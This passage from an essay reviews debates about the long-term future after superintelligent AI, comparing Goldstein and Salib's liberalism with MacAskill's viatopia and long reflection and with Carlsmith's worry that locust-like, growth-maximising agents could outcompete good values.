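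Democracy adds a way to correct mistakes. Voters don't have to know which policy is best, as long as they notice when things are going badly and can remove the government peacefully. Elections also change leaders' incentives. A dictator can stay in power by enriching a few generals, but a leader who needs the support of half the electorate can't afford to bribe that many people and does better by providing roads, schools and research. Goldstein and Salib admit that the rules will need major changes, for instance to stop people from buying elections by copying AIs.

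They also dispute the claim that linear theories leave little to trade. Hana could specialise in spacecraft and Wim in computing, and each could use the other's inventions. More galaxies move permanently out of reach every year, so faster spacecraft would give both of them more to use.

This is a good reason for them to cooperate, but it doesn't close the gap that Moorhouse and MacAskill describe. If specialisation raises the total from 100 to 120, Hana's half grows from 50 to 60, which is still less than the 100 she would get from sole control. On her theory, sharing is better than ruling alone only if cooperation more than doubles the total. That is possible, since a ruler might stifle invention, but Goldstein and Salib don't estimate the size of the effect.

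The efficiency argument is also limited, as they acknowledge, because it measures welfare by how far people satisfy their preferences. It therefore gives no reassurance to a hedonist, or to anyone who thinks that art and friendship are good whether or not people want them. Neither animals nor people who never exist can buy or vote for anything. A market could therefore be perfectly efficient and still contain several of the errors Moorhouse and MacAskill list.

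Goldstein and Salib can accept this and still defend liberalism. They say it would be the right choice even if it achieved only 10 per cent of the possible value, as long as no other institutions would achieve more. So the narrow-target argument may be correct about how much a liberal future would lose without identifying a better alternative.

### Viatopia and the long reflection

In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill recommends aiming for *viatopia*, an intermediate state from which society is on course for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. A teenager who doesn't know what career she wants can still see that a good education will help. In the same way, a society might seek wealth, knowledge, a low risk of catastrophe and fair ways of making decisions, while keeping many possible futures open. MacAskill doesn't propose a blueprint for the ideal society either, arguing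 that past utopias look dreadful to later generations and that ours probably would too. He also thinks that solving urgent problems one at a time isn't enough, because superintelligent AI will create many at once and people will need some way to decide which matter most.

Viatopia could take the form of the *long reflection*, an earlier idea that MacAskill and Ord promoted. Humanity would first make itself safe from disaster and then debate what the best society would be. MacAskill has written that this could be worth many centuries if it kept people from settling the stars or fixing their values too soon.

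Goldstein and Salib call these proposals "faint-hearted" liberalism, because they sound liberal but might not be in practice. They focus on MacAskill's formal definition of viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least half that of the best feasible outcome. Suppose a small group with good values could attempt a coup with a 20 per cent chance of success, and would then create a society worth 50 per cent of the best feasible outcome. A liberal society would certainly achieve 45 per cent. The coup has an expected value of only 10 per cent, but it is the only option that could lead to viatopia. Goldstein and Salib aren't sure which option MacAskill's approach would recommend.

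The example shows that a threshold makes a poor goal. It is less damaging to MacAskill's broader idea, because he and Moorhouse say elsewhere that the 50 per cent line has no special significance and that a gain of ten points is worth the same above or below it. Someone who follows that reasoning would reject the coup.

Their objection to the long reflection is more serious. An economy growing 3 per cent a year becomes more than 360 times larger in two centuries, so a society could hardly spend that time preparing for radical change unless it first stopped growing. If the reflection is just the public debate that free societies have, it adds nothing new. A superintelligent AI might do all the thinking in an hour, but people would then either have to obey its conclusions, which would be illiberal, or be free to ignore them.

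MacAskill could reply that society needs to block only the few steps it can't reverse, such as settling other galaxies, not all growth. That would restrict people much less. But someone would have to enforce a ban on leaving the solar system on everyone who could build a spaceship, possibly for centuries, and an authority able to do that would itself be dangerous.

### Whether good values can compete

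Goldstein and Salib believe that markets can produce good results even when the people in them are selfish. In a 2025 talk called "Can goodness compete?", Carlsmith assumed the opposite and looked more closely at how rivals might outcompete people who care about what is good.

Suppose two groups start out equally rich. One reinvests everything, and its wealth grows by 5 per cent a year. The other spends some of its income on art, leisure and care for the weak, and its wealth grows by 4 per cent. Even if both obey the law, after 500 years the first group is about 120 times as rich as the second and owns 99 per cent of their combined wealth.

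The second group could copy the first and enjoy its art later. Carlsmith takes the name for this idea, the *strategy-stealing assumption*, from Paul Christiano. If people with good values can use any strategy their rivals use, their values don't put them at a disadvantage. But the assumption may fail, because people who need care now can't wait 500 years for it, and someone who refuses to lie or exploit others has fewer strategies than someone who will do anything.

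Carlsmith's most worrying example is an agent with "locust-like" values, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. It might burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent sooner. An agent that wanted paperclips could agree with its rivals not to do this, because a burnt galaxy can't be made into paperclips. The locust-like agent would have no reason to agree, because it values burning galaxies. So moral trade would not prevent the burning, and neither would the gains from specialisation that Goldstein and Salib describe.

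He allows that a world of locusts could have some value, because locusts would need great intelligence to build spaceships, and consciousness might come with it. But he thinks the best futures would probably require people to limit competition, for example by forbidding anyone to create locusts. This alarms him too, because a government strong enough to enforce those limits could become tyrannical or stop all change. Goldstein and Salib value elections and the separation of powers because they keep any institution from becoming that dominant. A liberal state could ban locusts as it bans private armies, but it is unclear whether a loose federation of distant worlds could enforce the ban.

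### What evidence could decide between them

Part of the dispute is about physics. If settlers can easily defend a star system, locusts can take only what nobody has claimed, and the rest of us could keep a large share. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the chance that defence has the advantage in space at about 80 per cent, and estimated that leaving locusts unchecked would lose about a fifth of the future's value. Carlsmith was surprised that people were so confident. Better models of space warfare and travel, including whether burning more resources makes anyone travel faster, could narrow the range of estimates.

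Liberal societies have survived several economic revolutions, which gives Goldstein and Salib some support. But governments depended on human workers and soldiers throughout, and Carlsmith thinks a century or so of success is too small a sample of the political systems that might exist. The next few decades should provide better evidence. Goldstein and Salib predict that voters will demand a share of the wealth AI creates and that elected governments will provide it. They point to Norway, whose government still answers to its citizens despite its great oil wealth. If democracies stop responding to voters once AI does most of the work, or if firms that care only about growth keep displacing those with other aims, Carlsmith's worry will seem much more justified.

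The case for a long reflection depends on whether people agree more as they think for longer. Forethought compares moral views today to walkers who have each gone ten metres from the same spot and are still close together, but may be far apart after a hundred miles. Researchers could test this on a small scale by giving people with different values plenty of time and several independently trained AI advisers. If their views moved closer together, there would be more reason to delay for reflection, though they could still agree on something false.

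None of this evidence would show whether value is linear. Two people could agree on every fact about a common-sense utopia while one values it at 0.8 and the other at 0.0001.
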